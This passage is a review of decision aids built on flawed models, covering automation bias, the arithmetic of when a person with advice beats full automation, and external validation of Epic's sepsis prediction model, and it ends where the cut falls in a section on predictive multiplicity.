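# Flawed models in decision aids: over-reliance on advice compared with full automation

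## Decision aids, their models, and the choice between aiding and automation

A decision aid is a computer system that recommends a diagnosis, choice or plan to a person who makes the decision. Doctors use decision aids to choose treatments, pilots use them to find fuel-efficient routes and diagnose faults, and many drivers have one on their phones. The aid computes its advice from a model of the task, and because the model is imperfect, some of the advice will be wrong. A person who follows all of the advice will repeat the aid's mistakes, but will get no benefit from the aid by ignoring it all. An organisation can instead choose full automation, in which the system acts on its own output without a person deciding. Research on decision aids compares these arrangements, and much of it concerns over-reliance, in which people depend on an aid when it is wrong.

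*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013), a 1989 paper that went online much later, traces "decision support systems" to information systems and optimisation, "decision aids" to the psychology of judgment, and "expert systems" to artificial intelligence. The paper uses "decision aid" for all of them because they all recommend solutions. A map coloured by traffic speed gives a driver information, while "Take the ring road" is advice based on an analysis the driver did not do.

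### The model inside the aid

Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, drew the arrangement as a diagram with two models. In supervisory control, an operator sets goals for a computer, which then runs the machinery. The operator has a mental model of the process, built from training and experience. The aid has a computer model of the same process, which may consist of equations, if-then rules or, in newer systems, a function learned from data. The aid must also include goals, because it can't recommend an action without some ranking of outcomes.

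The two models can draw on different evidence, so each may be right where the other is wrong. In Sheridan's diagram, the aid receives only some of the measurements available to the operator and may receive others that the operator lacks.

A model can also be precise but wrong. Sheridan measured the knowledge in a model by how far it narrows the possibilities. If a machine can initially be in any of four equally likely states, a model that singles out one state contains log₂4 − log₂1 = 2 bits of knowledge, whether or not the machine is in that state. Sheridan used the term "calibration" for how well a model matches the truth or another model. An aid that gives a single precise answer has plenty of knowledge in this sense, but its user still has to consider its calibration.

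### How models go wrong

An invented route planner can illustrate the main flaws. An *incomplete model* omits something that matters to the decision. If the planner's map included a ferry crossing but no timetable, it could correctly direct a driver to the harbour by the quickest road, only for the driver to arrive after the last boat.

An *inappropriate model* has assumptions that do not hold for the case, population or purpose at hand. For example, a route planner that uses travel times from summer traffic might wrongly recommend a mountain pass as the fastest route in January, when snow has slowed traffic there.

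A *non-unique model* is one of several that the evidence supports equally well but that give different advice in some cases. Two versions of the planner might predict last year's journeys equally accurately, yet recommend different routes for tonight's journey, one by the ring road and the other through the city centre. The driver's phone runs one version and displays the ring road as the best route. This is *misplaced advice*, meaning advice that presents one of several equally supported answers as the only one. The term also covers advice that answers a different question from the user's or serves a different goal, such as the fastest route for somebody who wanted to avoid tolls.

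Ossorio and Schneider (1982), in *Decisions and Decision Aids*, reported that quite different models often predict human judgments equally well and still lead to different choices much of the time. For example, if two models each match a person's yes-or-no judgments in 80 cases out of 100, and their 20 misses fall on different cases, the models disagree with each other in 40 cases, and overall accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

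A decision aid can just as easily be given the wrong goal. Sheridan thought that a precise statement of what an operator wants is "seldom if ever available", partly because people do not know what they want until they see what they can have. A designer who needs a goal to compute with therefore has to guess one. Human advisers have a similar problem. Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), described studies of people who sought help with a university's computers. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for specific facts, thought about the problem and offered a solution, often to a problem similar to the user's but not the same.

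These flaws overlap. A route planner designed for cars may have no bridge heights in its map, which doesn't matter to a car driver. For a lorry driver, the same model is both inappropriate, because it assumes a car, and incomplete, because it has no heights. Either description explains why the lorry gets stuck. Each flaw can also produce more than one kind of advice. The missing ferry timetable makes the advice outright wrong if an inland road would have been quicker, and the summer travel times give the right answer on any winter day when ploughs have cleared the roads.

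An experiment in Sheridan's report has the same ambiguity. Frank Laritz studied a network of resistors with eight possible faults and wrote rules for identifying the fault from the network's inputs and outputs. He derived the rules from single, complete failures, and they were right for all eight of those and for the case with no fault. When two resistors failed together, the rules identified a real fault in 18 of 28 cases, and when one resistor failed only partly, in 4 of 8. The flaw could be described as omitting combined and partial faults, or as assuming that only one resistor fails at a time and fails completely. Sharp failure in situations that the designers did not foresee is called *brittleness*. It is not inevitable. On a simpler network, one participant's rules worked for every combined and partial fault that Laritz tried.

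### Aiding, automation and what lies between

Sheridan identified two places for a computer model of a process. In an automatic controller, the model estimates quantities that are inconvenient to measure, and the controller acts on the estimates. In a decision aid, the model supplies advice through a user interface and answers the operator's queries. In *aiding*, the system advises and a person decides, whereas under *full automation* the system's output takes effect without a person's decision. A model can have the same flaw in either place, but with aiding a person can reject the flawed advice before it has consequences.

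Many arrangements fall between aiding and full automation. The *degree of automation* is how much of the work the system does, from gathering information to acting. A route planner might only display traffic, or it might rank a few routes, announce a single one, or steer the car unless the driver objects.

A system presented as a decision aid can also become automated in practice. Woods imagined a computer consultant that decides which data it needs, has the user type them in, and then produces a solution. The user is responsible for the outcome but can only accept or override that solution. Woods feared that users would end up either rejecting every solution or giving up the decision altogether, because a mistaken override could have too serious consequences for them. If they gave up the decision, the system would be effectively automated, even with a person still present.

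Ossorio and Schneider argued that decision aids have a place because neither people nor models meet all the requirements of a good decision flawlessly. Those requirements are knowledge of the situation and the options, an assessment of what each option would lead to, principles for choosing, and the ability to apply them. If people met them flawlessly, they would need no aids, and if a model did, a machine could make the decisions automatically. Lehner and colleagues likewise call an infallible advisory system "almost a contradiction in terms". When a device practically never fails, people stop treating its output as advice and hand over the job, as a pilot does with an autopilot in good weather.

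Aiding therefore presupposes both a flawed model and a user who can correct it. Lehner and colleagues calculate that users who cannot tell good advice from bad may do worse by considering each recommendation than by always accepting or always ignoring the aid. Woods described the user in this role as a filter for poor machine solutions, whose performance depends separately on how well the user distinguishes correct from incorrect solutions and on how much evidence the user needs before accepting one. Users who accept everything and users who reject everything are at opposite extremes in the evidence they need, but neither group is filtering. In 1985 Woods thought that very little was known about how well people filter solutions.

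The argument from flawed models has limits. Even with a flawless model of the process, somebody would have to supply the goals and answer for the results. A flawed model also does not rule out automation, because a system that acts alone may still err less often, or less seriously, than a person with or without its advice. Ossorio and Schneider would probably have disagreed, since they held that decisions depend completely on the particular situation and called blind rule-following "a prescription for disaster". The autopilot seems a fair counterexample, at least in good weather.

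### Names for the errors

In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their collaborators studied how automated aids affect the judgment of pilots and students, and called the effect *automation bias*. The term appears in the subtitle of their 1996 paper, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. *Automation Bias* (1998), also by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes a mental shortcut in which a person uses the aid's output instead of seeking and weighing other information.

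Over-reliance on advice leads to two kinds of error, and an experiment by Skitka, reported in *Automation*, showed both. Students flew simulated flights with gauges to watch and a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told them that the gauges were always accurate but that the aid was not always accurate.

- An *omission error* is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. A gauge enters its red zone, the aid displays nothing, and the student does nothing.
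- A *commission error* is following wrong advice although other available information contradicts it. The aid recommends pressing a button, the gauge reads normal, and the student presses the button.

Errors are evidence of automation bias, but they can occur without it. A pilot who checks every instrument, thinks hard and still reaches the wrong conclusion has not used the aid as a substitute for checking or thinking. Skitka also distinguished between people who never look at contradictory information and people who see it but discount it. Both fit the definition, but they presumably need different remedies. Later usage is looser. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes people who favour a system's output even when other information contradicts it. That description fits commission errors better than omission errors, where the aid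 may have produced no output.

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to warning systems. *Compliance* is acting when the aid signals a need to act. *Reliance*, in the narrow sense, is refraining from action when the aid is silent. An aid can merit one and not the other. For example, an aid might perform 1,000 engine checks, 10 of which involve real faults. If it flags 9 of the faults and also raises 50 false alarms, only 9 of its 59 alerts are genuine, about 15%, while 940 of its 941 silences are correct. A mechanic would do well to rely on the silence, and to inspect the engine after an alert before deciding whether to take it apart.

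Neither compliance nor reliance is an error in itself. Complying with a wrong alert despite other evidence is a commission error, and relying on the aid's silence when it should have given an alert produces an omission error. *Over-reliance* covers both, so it is broader than "reliance" in the narrow sense.

*Complacency*, a related idea, means reduced monitoring of an automated system. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Automation bias concerns how a person uses an aid's output to reach a decision, and it includes acting on bad advice that the person has read correctly. The two overlap, most obviously in omission errors, and the review gives attention a central part in both. But general inattentiveness doesn't explain omission errors.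 Skitka gave a second group of students the same events without an aid, and they missed far fewer of the events that the aid had failed to announce to the first group.

People also reject good advice. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, a study of aircraft-conflict decisions made with and without a 90% reliable aid, treats disregarding correct advice as a risk alongside acting on incorrect advice. Making people sceptical of all advice would reduce over-reliance but lead them to reject more correct advice.

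### The comparison that the evidence has to make

To find out whether an aid helps its user, and whether the user improves on the aid, researchers need to score the person alone, the aid alone, and the two together. They also need to separate the cases where the aid is right from those where it is wrong.

| | Cases where the aid is right | Cases where the aid is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Successes that needed no aid | Successes that bad advice puts at risk |
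| Person with aid | A gain over the person alone is the benefit of good advice | A loss against the person alone is the harm from over-reliance |
| Aid alone | All correct, by definition | None correct, by definition |

Skitka's experiment comes close to allowing a comparison of the aid alone, people alone and people using the aid. The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong directive on 6, so it would have scored 88 on its own. Students with and without the aid faced the same events. Averaging their results over all 100 events would mix the aid's benefit with its harm and count every error equally, which is a poor guide if the rare failures are the ones that cause crashes.

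Studies that don't test the aid alone can show that people do better with advice, but not that the person improves on the aid. Woods wanted the person and machine together to outperform either one separately, and warned that they might do worse than the machine by itself. Lehner and colleagues complained that most evaluations tested an aid as a whole, so an improvement might come entirely from the information on its screen rather than its recommendations. A fair test of the advice gives the unaided person the same information without the recommendation.

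## Probability models of when fallible advice helps

Lehner and colleagues started their calculation with an aid that is right on 70% of problems and a user who is right on 60% without it. The user knows the aid makes mistakes, so they consider each recommendation and accept half of them. After rejecting one, the user has to solve the problem in the remaining time and gets only 40% of these problems right.

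Out of 100 problems, the user accepts the advice on 50 and gets 35 of them right. On the other 50 the user gets 20 right. The total is 55, which is worse than either would do alone. As a probability:

.7 × .5 + .4 × .5 = .55

This user can't tell good advice from bad, so the advice accepted is no better than the advice rejected. The pair's score is a weighted average of 70% and 40%, and it peaks at 70% when the user accepts everything. The user must accept more than two-thirds of the advice to beat working alone. Much of the loss in accuracy comes from the time spent considering the advice. If that took no time, and the user still got 60% right after rejecting advice, the pair would score 65%, which is better than the user alone but worse than the aid.

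Lehner and colleagues expected two objections. The first was that people might not second-guess an aid with a better record than their own. They thought people would, because people are reluctant to hand responsibility to a fallible algorithm even when they know it is more accurate. The second was that studying the aid's reasoning might help users even after rejecting its advice. They replied that the aid could then show its partial analysis without making a recommendation.

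Lehner and colleagues give a weaker answer to a third objection, that users accept good advice more often than bad. They replied that this would require the less accurate problem solver to outperform the more accurate one before attempting the problem. But checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, a driver who cannot work out the quickest route across a region can still notice that the recommended route depends on a ferry that has stopped for the night.

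### When a person improves on the aid

To allow for users with some ability to tell good advice from bad, Lehner and colleagues extended the calculation. Let p be the aid's accuracy, a₁ the chance that the user accepts right advice, a₀ the chance that the user accepts wrong advice, and u the user's accuracy after rejecting advice. Then the chance of a correct final answer is:

p·a₁ + u·p(1 − a₁) + u(1 − p)(1 − a₀)

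The terms cover the cases where the user accepts right advice, rejects right advice but still finds the answer, or rejects wrong advice and then finds the right answer. Wrong advice that the user accepts contributes nothing.

If the user in the original example accepts 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, the pair's score rises from .55 to .66. Lehner and colleagues judged that this more than made up for the loss from considering the advice. The pair scores higher than the unaided user (.60) but lower than the aid alone (.70). In another of their cases, the aid is right only 55% of the time, less often than the user, but the user accepts 90% of its right advice and only 10% of its wrong advice. The pair scores .68, better than either alone.

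To compare aiding with full automation, it is enough to count the problems on which the two arrangements give different results. Aiding gains a correct answer when the user rejects wrong advice and then solves the problem. It loses one when the user rejects right advice and then gets the problem wrong. Aiding therefore beats automation only if:

u(1 − p)(1 − a₀) > (1 − u)p(1 − a₁)

With p = .7, u = .4 and a₁ = .7, the right-hand side is .6 × .7 × .3 = .126. The left-hand side can't exceed .4 × .3 = .12, even if a₀ is zero, so this user could reject every piece of wrong advice and still do worse than the aid alone. If the user accepts 90% of right advice instead, the right-hand side falls to .042, and the user does better than the aid alone as long as a₀ is below .65, which allows for accepting more than half of the wrong advice.

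A more accurate aid is harder to improve on, because it leaves the user fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to wrongly reject. With u still at .4, a user who never accepts wrong advice must accept more than 71% of the right advice to outperform an aid that is right 70% of the time, and more than 93% if the aid is right 90% of the time.

In this formula, automation bias appears as a high a₀. This includes commission errors, and omission errors if silence counts as advice that nothing is wrong. But a high a₀ does not prove automation bias.

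The formula can also be used to calculate how scepticism affects the pair's score. With the 70% aid and u = .4, cutting a₀ by ten percentage points raises the score by 1.2 points, while cutting a₁ by ten lowers it by 4.2. With a 90% aid, the gain is 0.4 points and the loss is 5.4. A warning that reduces acceptance of right and wrong advice equally would therefore lower overall accuracy.

Users can also do well without knowing anything about the aid's weak spots, if they know their own. Lehner and colleagues imagined someone who predicts correctly, 70% of the time, whether they could solve a problem unaided. This person works alone when expecting to succeed and otherwise accepts the advice. With the original accuracies of 60% and 70%, and assuming that the prediction takes no time, the score is:

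.7 × .6 + .7 × .3 × .6 + .7 × .7 × .4 = .742

There is some evidence that people can be taught to rely on an aid selectively. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) told people how accurate an aid was and gave them training and feedback on their own accuracy. Comparing the two accuracy levels encouraged people to use the aid in this way.

### Shared errors

If the user is wrong on 40% of problems, the aid is wrong on 30%, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right on 88% of problems (1 − .4 × .3). That is the highest accuracy that perfect selection between their answers could achieve. If the user can solve only problems that the aid also solves, the limit is 70%, which the aid achieves alone.

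Lehner and colleagues tried this extreme case with the moderately discriminating user, who accepts 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice. The user and aid together scored .67. Because their earlier result was .66, which they misquoted as .68, they concluded that shared errors usually have a small effect. But the new case also raises the user's overall accuracy after rejecting advice from .4 to .6, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared errors. A user with that accuracy and independent errors would score .742, so the shared errors lowered the score by about seven points. Shared errors also make it impossible to beat automation, since a user who rejects wrong advice never finds the right answer.

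An aid's usefulness depends on whether its errors overlap with those of the person using it. An expert who uses a faithful copy of their own reasoning will find it wrong most often on the problems they also get wrong. Lehner and colleagues suggested that the popular idea of designing aids to mimic human experts may therefore be misguided. Such an aid could still be very useful to a novice, who may make different errors.

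*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a medical example to show how much more informative two opinions are when their errors are independent. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor flags 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't, and an AI system has the same rates. Because the disease is rare, a flag from either one, considered alone, means only a 6.5% chance that the patient is ill. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%. If they always flagged the same patients, the chance would still be 6.5%.

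A doctor who mistakes agreement based on shared clues for independent confirmation will be far too confident. Amin and colleagues call this mistake *correlation neglect* and model it with a person and an AI system who estimate the same quantity from a common pool of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person combines the two estimates sensibly but treats them as independent, and so counts the shared clues twice.

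In this model, advice always helps if the overlap, λ, is below one half. Above that, advice from a weak AI makes the person's estimates worse. The AI's precision, τ, is one divided by the variance of its error, and the person's own information and the background knowledge each have a precision of 1. The expected squared error is then 1/2 for the person alone, 1/(1 + τ) for the AI alone, and 1/(2 + τ) + 2λτ/(2 + τ)² for the person with the AI. If the overlap is two-thirds, an AI with a precision of 0.3 raises the person's error from .50 to .51. At a precision of 1, the person with the AI has an error of .48, against .50 for either alone. At 1.4, the person with the AI has an error of .46, but the AI alone has an error of .42.

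Amin and colleagues conclude that full automation will eventually outperform a person using AI advice if the AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. But if the AI can't access most of what the person knows, such as how a patient looks and moves, it may run out of new clues before it outperforms the pair. They advise designers to train AI systems to predict what people miss, which is close to the advice of Lehner and colleagues.

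### Costs, compromises and guarantees

The accept-or-reject formula counts every mistake equally. If some mistakes do more harm than others, we can multiply each side of the break-even condition by the average harm of the mistakes it counts. The user who accepts only 70% of right advice could not beat the aid on accuracy, however vigilant they were. But if the mistakes this user corrects do twice as much harm as those they introduce, aiding does less harm than full automation whenever a₀ is below about .48. An organisation that fears a few disastrous errors may therefore have good reason to keep a person who lowers average accuracy, if that person catches those errors.

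The formula also treats answers as either right or wrong. Lehner and colleagues thought their analysis would hold "substantially unchanged" for better and worse solutions, but this seems doubtful where compromise is possible. If an aid's forecast is ten units too high and the user's is ten too low, their average is exactly right, though neither accepting nor rejecting the advice would have produced it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) distinguishes *complementarity*, in which a person and an AI system together outperform either alone, from mere reliance, partly because the pair may average their predictions or settle on an answer that neither proposed at first.

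No general rule for combining opinions can guarantee complementarity. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) considered yes-or-no questions on which each party gives a calibrated probability, meaning that the answer is yes in 80% of the cases to which it assigns 80%. They proved that any fixed rule for combining these probabilities into an answer will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it practically always follows the same party. This applies to averaging the probabilities and to siding with the more confident party.

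A person's confidence can be accurate overall but misleading in the cases where a decision aid disagrees. Suppose a doctor is 95% sure of the diagnosis in each of 100 cases and is right in 95. The aid disagrees in six cases, including all five that the doctor got wrong and one that the doctor got right. If the doctor overrules the aid each time because of that 95% confidence, the doctor will be right in one of the six.

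Certainty is an exception. If one party is calibrated and completely certain, the other's opinion can't change that, so it is safe to let the second party decide every case except those where the first is certain. For example, a driver may know that the last ferry has gone. Being nearly certain is not enough to guarantee this safety.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean that averaging usually fails. It also doesn't apply when someone has records of how the two parties' answers and errors are related. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) develops a statistical model for combining human and machine classifications that allows for the different ways people and algorithms express confidence. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025) adapts that approach and estimates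 from data how strongly the two sets of judgments correlate. Other methods use such records to route each case to the person or the machine. All of these methods need past cases with known answers, which a user with a new aid won't have.

### Comparing people with the models

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested how efficiently people combine an aid's judgment with their own. In three experiments, 113 participants judged whether images of blue and orange dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with and without an aid they knew was right 93% of the time. Their hit and false-alarm rates imply that they were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid. They would have reached 93% by always following the aid, so they met only the minimum standard in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, which is to beat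 the unaided person.

Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven rules that a pair could use. They measured sensitivity, or how well the pair could tell the two kinds of image apart, on a scale where 0 is chance and 5 is nearly perfect. The aid alone had a sensitivity of 3.

| Rule | How the pair decides | Predicted minus actual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Average the two strengths of evidence, with more weight on the more accurate party | +1.00 |
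| Uniform weighting | Average them with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | The person requires less evidence for the aid's answer than for the other, by the ideal amount | +0.69 |
| No/no | Answer "blue" only if both parties do | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Always use the more accurate party's answer | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Side with the aid at random in 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
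| Coin flip | Settle disagreements by tossing a coin | −0.27 |

Probability matching came closest, but people probably weren't using it, since they sided with the aid less consistently than that rule requires. Two other explanations fitted about equally well. People may have required less evidence to accept the aid's answer, as they should, but not by enough. Or each person may have sided with the aid at a fixed rate when they disagreed with it, with rates spread evenly from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley favoured the first explanation because they doubted that people would have no common tendency. On that account, people's main fault was using the aid too little rather than over-relying on it.

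In two of the experiments, the aid displayed a number showing how strong its evidence was. Participants could have followed the aid when the number was high and relied on what they saw when it was low. They seem to have ignored the number, because the aid improved their sensitivity by similar amounts with it (0.48 and 0.58) and without it (0.55).

The air-traffic study in *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* had a better result. Twenty-four students and other volunteers each made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other, half of them with the aid, which was right 90% of the time. Alone, they were right 89% of the time. Right advice raised this to 94%, and wrong advice lowered it to 73%. Overall accuracy with the aid was therefore about 92%, slightly better than the people or the aid alone.

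The break-even condition is simpler for a choice between two answers, because rejecting the advice means giving the other answer. Aiding is more accurate than full automation if (1 − p)(1 − a₀) is greater than p(1 − a₁). Here the gain was .1 × .73 = .073 and the loss was .9 × .06 = .054. Unlike the aid in the dot experiments, this one was barely more accurate than its users, which made it easier to improve on. The scoring also favoured vigilance, because the penalty for accepting wrong advice was nine times the penalty for other errors. A participant who accepted everything would have earned no bonus. Participants were told that this penalty was much larger, but not its exact size.

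The study also fitted a model of how people reached each decision. In the model, evidence for "conflict" and for "no conflict" builds up separately, and whichever reaches its threshold first determines the response. Advice mostly slowed down the other response rather than speeding up the recommended one, so a participant still had to look at the aircraft before responding. Consistent with this, correct responses took about 2.5 seconds when the advice was wrong, compared with 2.0 seconds on matching problems without advice.

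The participants who gained most from right advice also tended to lose most from wrong advice, with a correlation of .79, so a high a₁ and a low a₀ seem hard to combine. People may also change how they use an aid as it improves. In a 2023 follow-up, *Automated decision aids*, participants mostly treated low-reliability aids as advisers, but they used the advice from high-reliability aids directly as evidence for a response.

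In both the dot experiments and the 24-person study, the aid's errors were random and unrelated to how hard a case was for the person, which makes them easier to correct. But an aid that works from the same image as its user will often fail on the same difficult cases.

### Complementarity in clinical studies

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reanalysed seven studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an aid's answer and then made a final decision. For questions with two possible answers, they proved that a person with the aid beats the aid alone only if people end up right after wrong advice more often than wrong after right advice. This is the break-even condition expressed in counts. A similar comparison determines whether a person with the aid beats the person alone.

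| Study | Doctors alone | Aid alone | Doctors with aid | Wrong advice, right decision | Right advice, wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Endoscopy: small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
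| Endoscopy: colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |

The aid improved the doctors' accuracy in all seven studies, but doctors using the aid were more accurate than both the doctors alone and the aid alone in only three. In those three, the aid was less accurate than the doctors. Campagner and colleagues describe the other four as a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger aid discourages people from correcting it.

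Their counts suggest a different explanation. In the four unsuccessful studies, doctors whose first diagnosis was right kept it against wrong advice 85% to 91% of the time. Doctors in the successful colorectal study did so only 64% of the time. Rejecting good advice hurt the unsuccessful pairs. When the doctors' first diagnosis was wrong and the aid was right, they kept their own answer in 59% to 84% of cases. Making a diagnosis before seeing the advice may have encouraged this, but the colorectal doctors also diagnosed first, and they kept a wrong answer against right advice only 23% of the time.

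## Tests of the models themselves

The accept-or-reject formula treats p, the aid's accuracy, as a single known number. Researchers measure p by running the aid's model on cases with known outcomes and scoring its answers, with no user involved. The score depends on which cases they choose and what they count as a right answer. For models learned from data, it sometimes also depends on chance events during training.

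### Incomplete models

Suppose the route planner with no ferry timetable makes 1,000 recommendations, and 20 of them send drivers to a harbour after the last boat. If it is right on 95% of the other 980, its overall accuracy is 93.1%. The same planner with a timetable might score 95%. The overall scores differ by only 1.9 percentage points, even though the first planner is wrong for every driver who arrives after the last boat. Testers will see this only if they score those journeys separately, which requires recording the variable that the model omits. A model can also omit uncertainty, as in a flight planner that treated weather forecasts as certain.

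American hospitals use a model from Epic Systems, a patient-record software company, to score each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic found that the second version's scores varied too much in a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, and advised discarding those scores.

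Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed this advice in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. They therefore had to exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. These patients accounted for 9.8% of septic visits at Emory Healthcare and 30.1% at the University of Michigan.

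The published accuracy figures exclude these patients. For each site, Wong and colleagues chose the alert threshold that caught 60% of the remaining septic patients. At Michigan, that is about 42% of all septic patients (.6 × .699). Doctors presumably recognise some of the others on arrival, and a hospital can narrow the gap by running blood counts faster. But a hospital that read only the 60% figure would expect the aid to catch far more septic patients than it does.

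### Inappropriate models

A model can do well in its developers' tests because those tests rely on the same wrong assumptions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink predicted the diagnosis well in the training images and in any test images from the same source. An aid that helps to make the diagnosis would usually be given images of lesions that no one had marked yet.

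*External validation*, which means testing a model somewhere other than where it was developed, can expose such assumptions. The first version of the Epic sepsis model, released in 2018, was already in use at hundreds of hospitals when researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at Michigan. Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

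Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 843 of these (33%) and missed 1,709. It also flagged 6,128 hospitalisations without sepsis, so only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the septic patients it caught. The model identified 183 who had not received them in time, or about one for every 38 patients flagged.

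Much of the gap between the two AUROC figures comes from different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A model that raises its score because a doctor has ordered antibiotics may be accurate on Epic's definition, but it is unsuitable for early warning because it relies on a clue the doctor already has.

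Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit attending physicians and nurses, as Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce the number of alerts, but the model would miss even more cases than the 67% it already missed. Changing the threshold also cannot improve the AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds.

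Later studies supported the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results for the first version of the sepsis model from 11 sites, including Michigan. Nine of the sites were hospitals in a single study, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Michigan Medicine) reported that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. Patel and colleagues found that Epic's model of general deterioration did better in external tests, with an AUROC of 0.79, almost the same as Epic's own figure of 0.80.

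Epic released the second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can adjust it to their own records. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, and the second did better at every site.

| Version | Who tested it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First | Epic, three sites | 0.76–0.83 |
| First | Patel and colleagues, pooled from 11 sites | 0.65 |
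| First | Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 0.65–0.84 |
| Second | Epic, three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| Second | Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 0.82–0.92 |

All four health systems had adjusted the second version before using it, so the results may not apply to hospitals that don't. The threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital can't safely copy another's setting. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first.

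The AUROCs in the table also make the alerts that doctors see look better than they are. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many validations count each patient once, for example by their highest score. But doctors have to respond to scores as they arrive. Wong and colleagues found that 13% to 26% of the patients the second version flagged had sepsis at some point in their stay, but only 2% to 4% of the individual scores above the threshold came in the four hours before onset.

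### An aid that did not help experts

A model can also be inappropriate because its users already have a better one. LeMay and Wild (1988), in *Why some decision aids work and others do not*, explored why a computer aid had failed to improve the performance of expert operators. The paper's index terms suggest that the task involved tracking underwater vehicles. They considered four explanations:

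- The aid's statistical model may have suited the task less well than the model in a skilled operator's head. LeMay and Wild presented data suggesting that this was what happened.
- The aid may have told the operators nothing that they did not already know from experience.
- Some kinds of aid may strengthen people's biases, because computer-generated decisions seem more valid than they are.
- The aid may have produced so many possibilities that the operators ignored most of them.

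Only the first explanation can be tested without users, by scoring the aid's model against a model of the experts' own reasoning. The second, the problem of shared clues, depends on who the user is, since a novice might have learned something from the same screen. A score for the aid alone could not distinguish between the third and fourth, which predict that operators will trust the computer too much or disregard most of its output, respectively.

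### Non-unique models

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described the *Rashomon effect*, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Several models may fit the same data about equally well but explain it differently, so he warned against drawing conclusions about the world from just one of them. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) used the term *predictive multiplicity* for the existence of equally good models with conflicting predictions. Conflicting predictions matter more than conflicting explanations to someone receiving advice.

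Accuracy limits how often two yes-or-no models can disagree, because they give different answers only when exactly one of them is wrong. Two models that are each 80% accurate can disagree on up to 40 cases out of 100. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 32 on average. If the best model has an error rate of R and its rival's is at most ε higher, they can disagree on at most 2R + ε of cases. A rival with 79% accuracy could therefore disagree with an 80% accurate model on up to 41% of cases.

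Marx and colleagues proposed two measures, both based on the set of models whose error rates are within a chosen tolerance ε of the best one:

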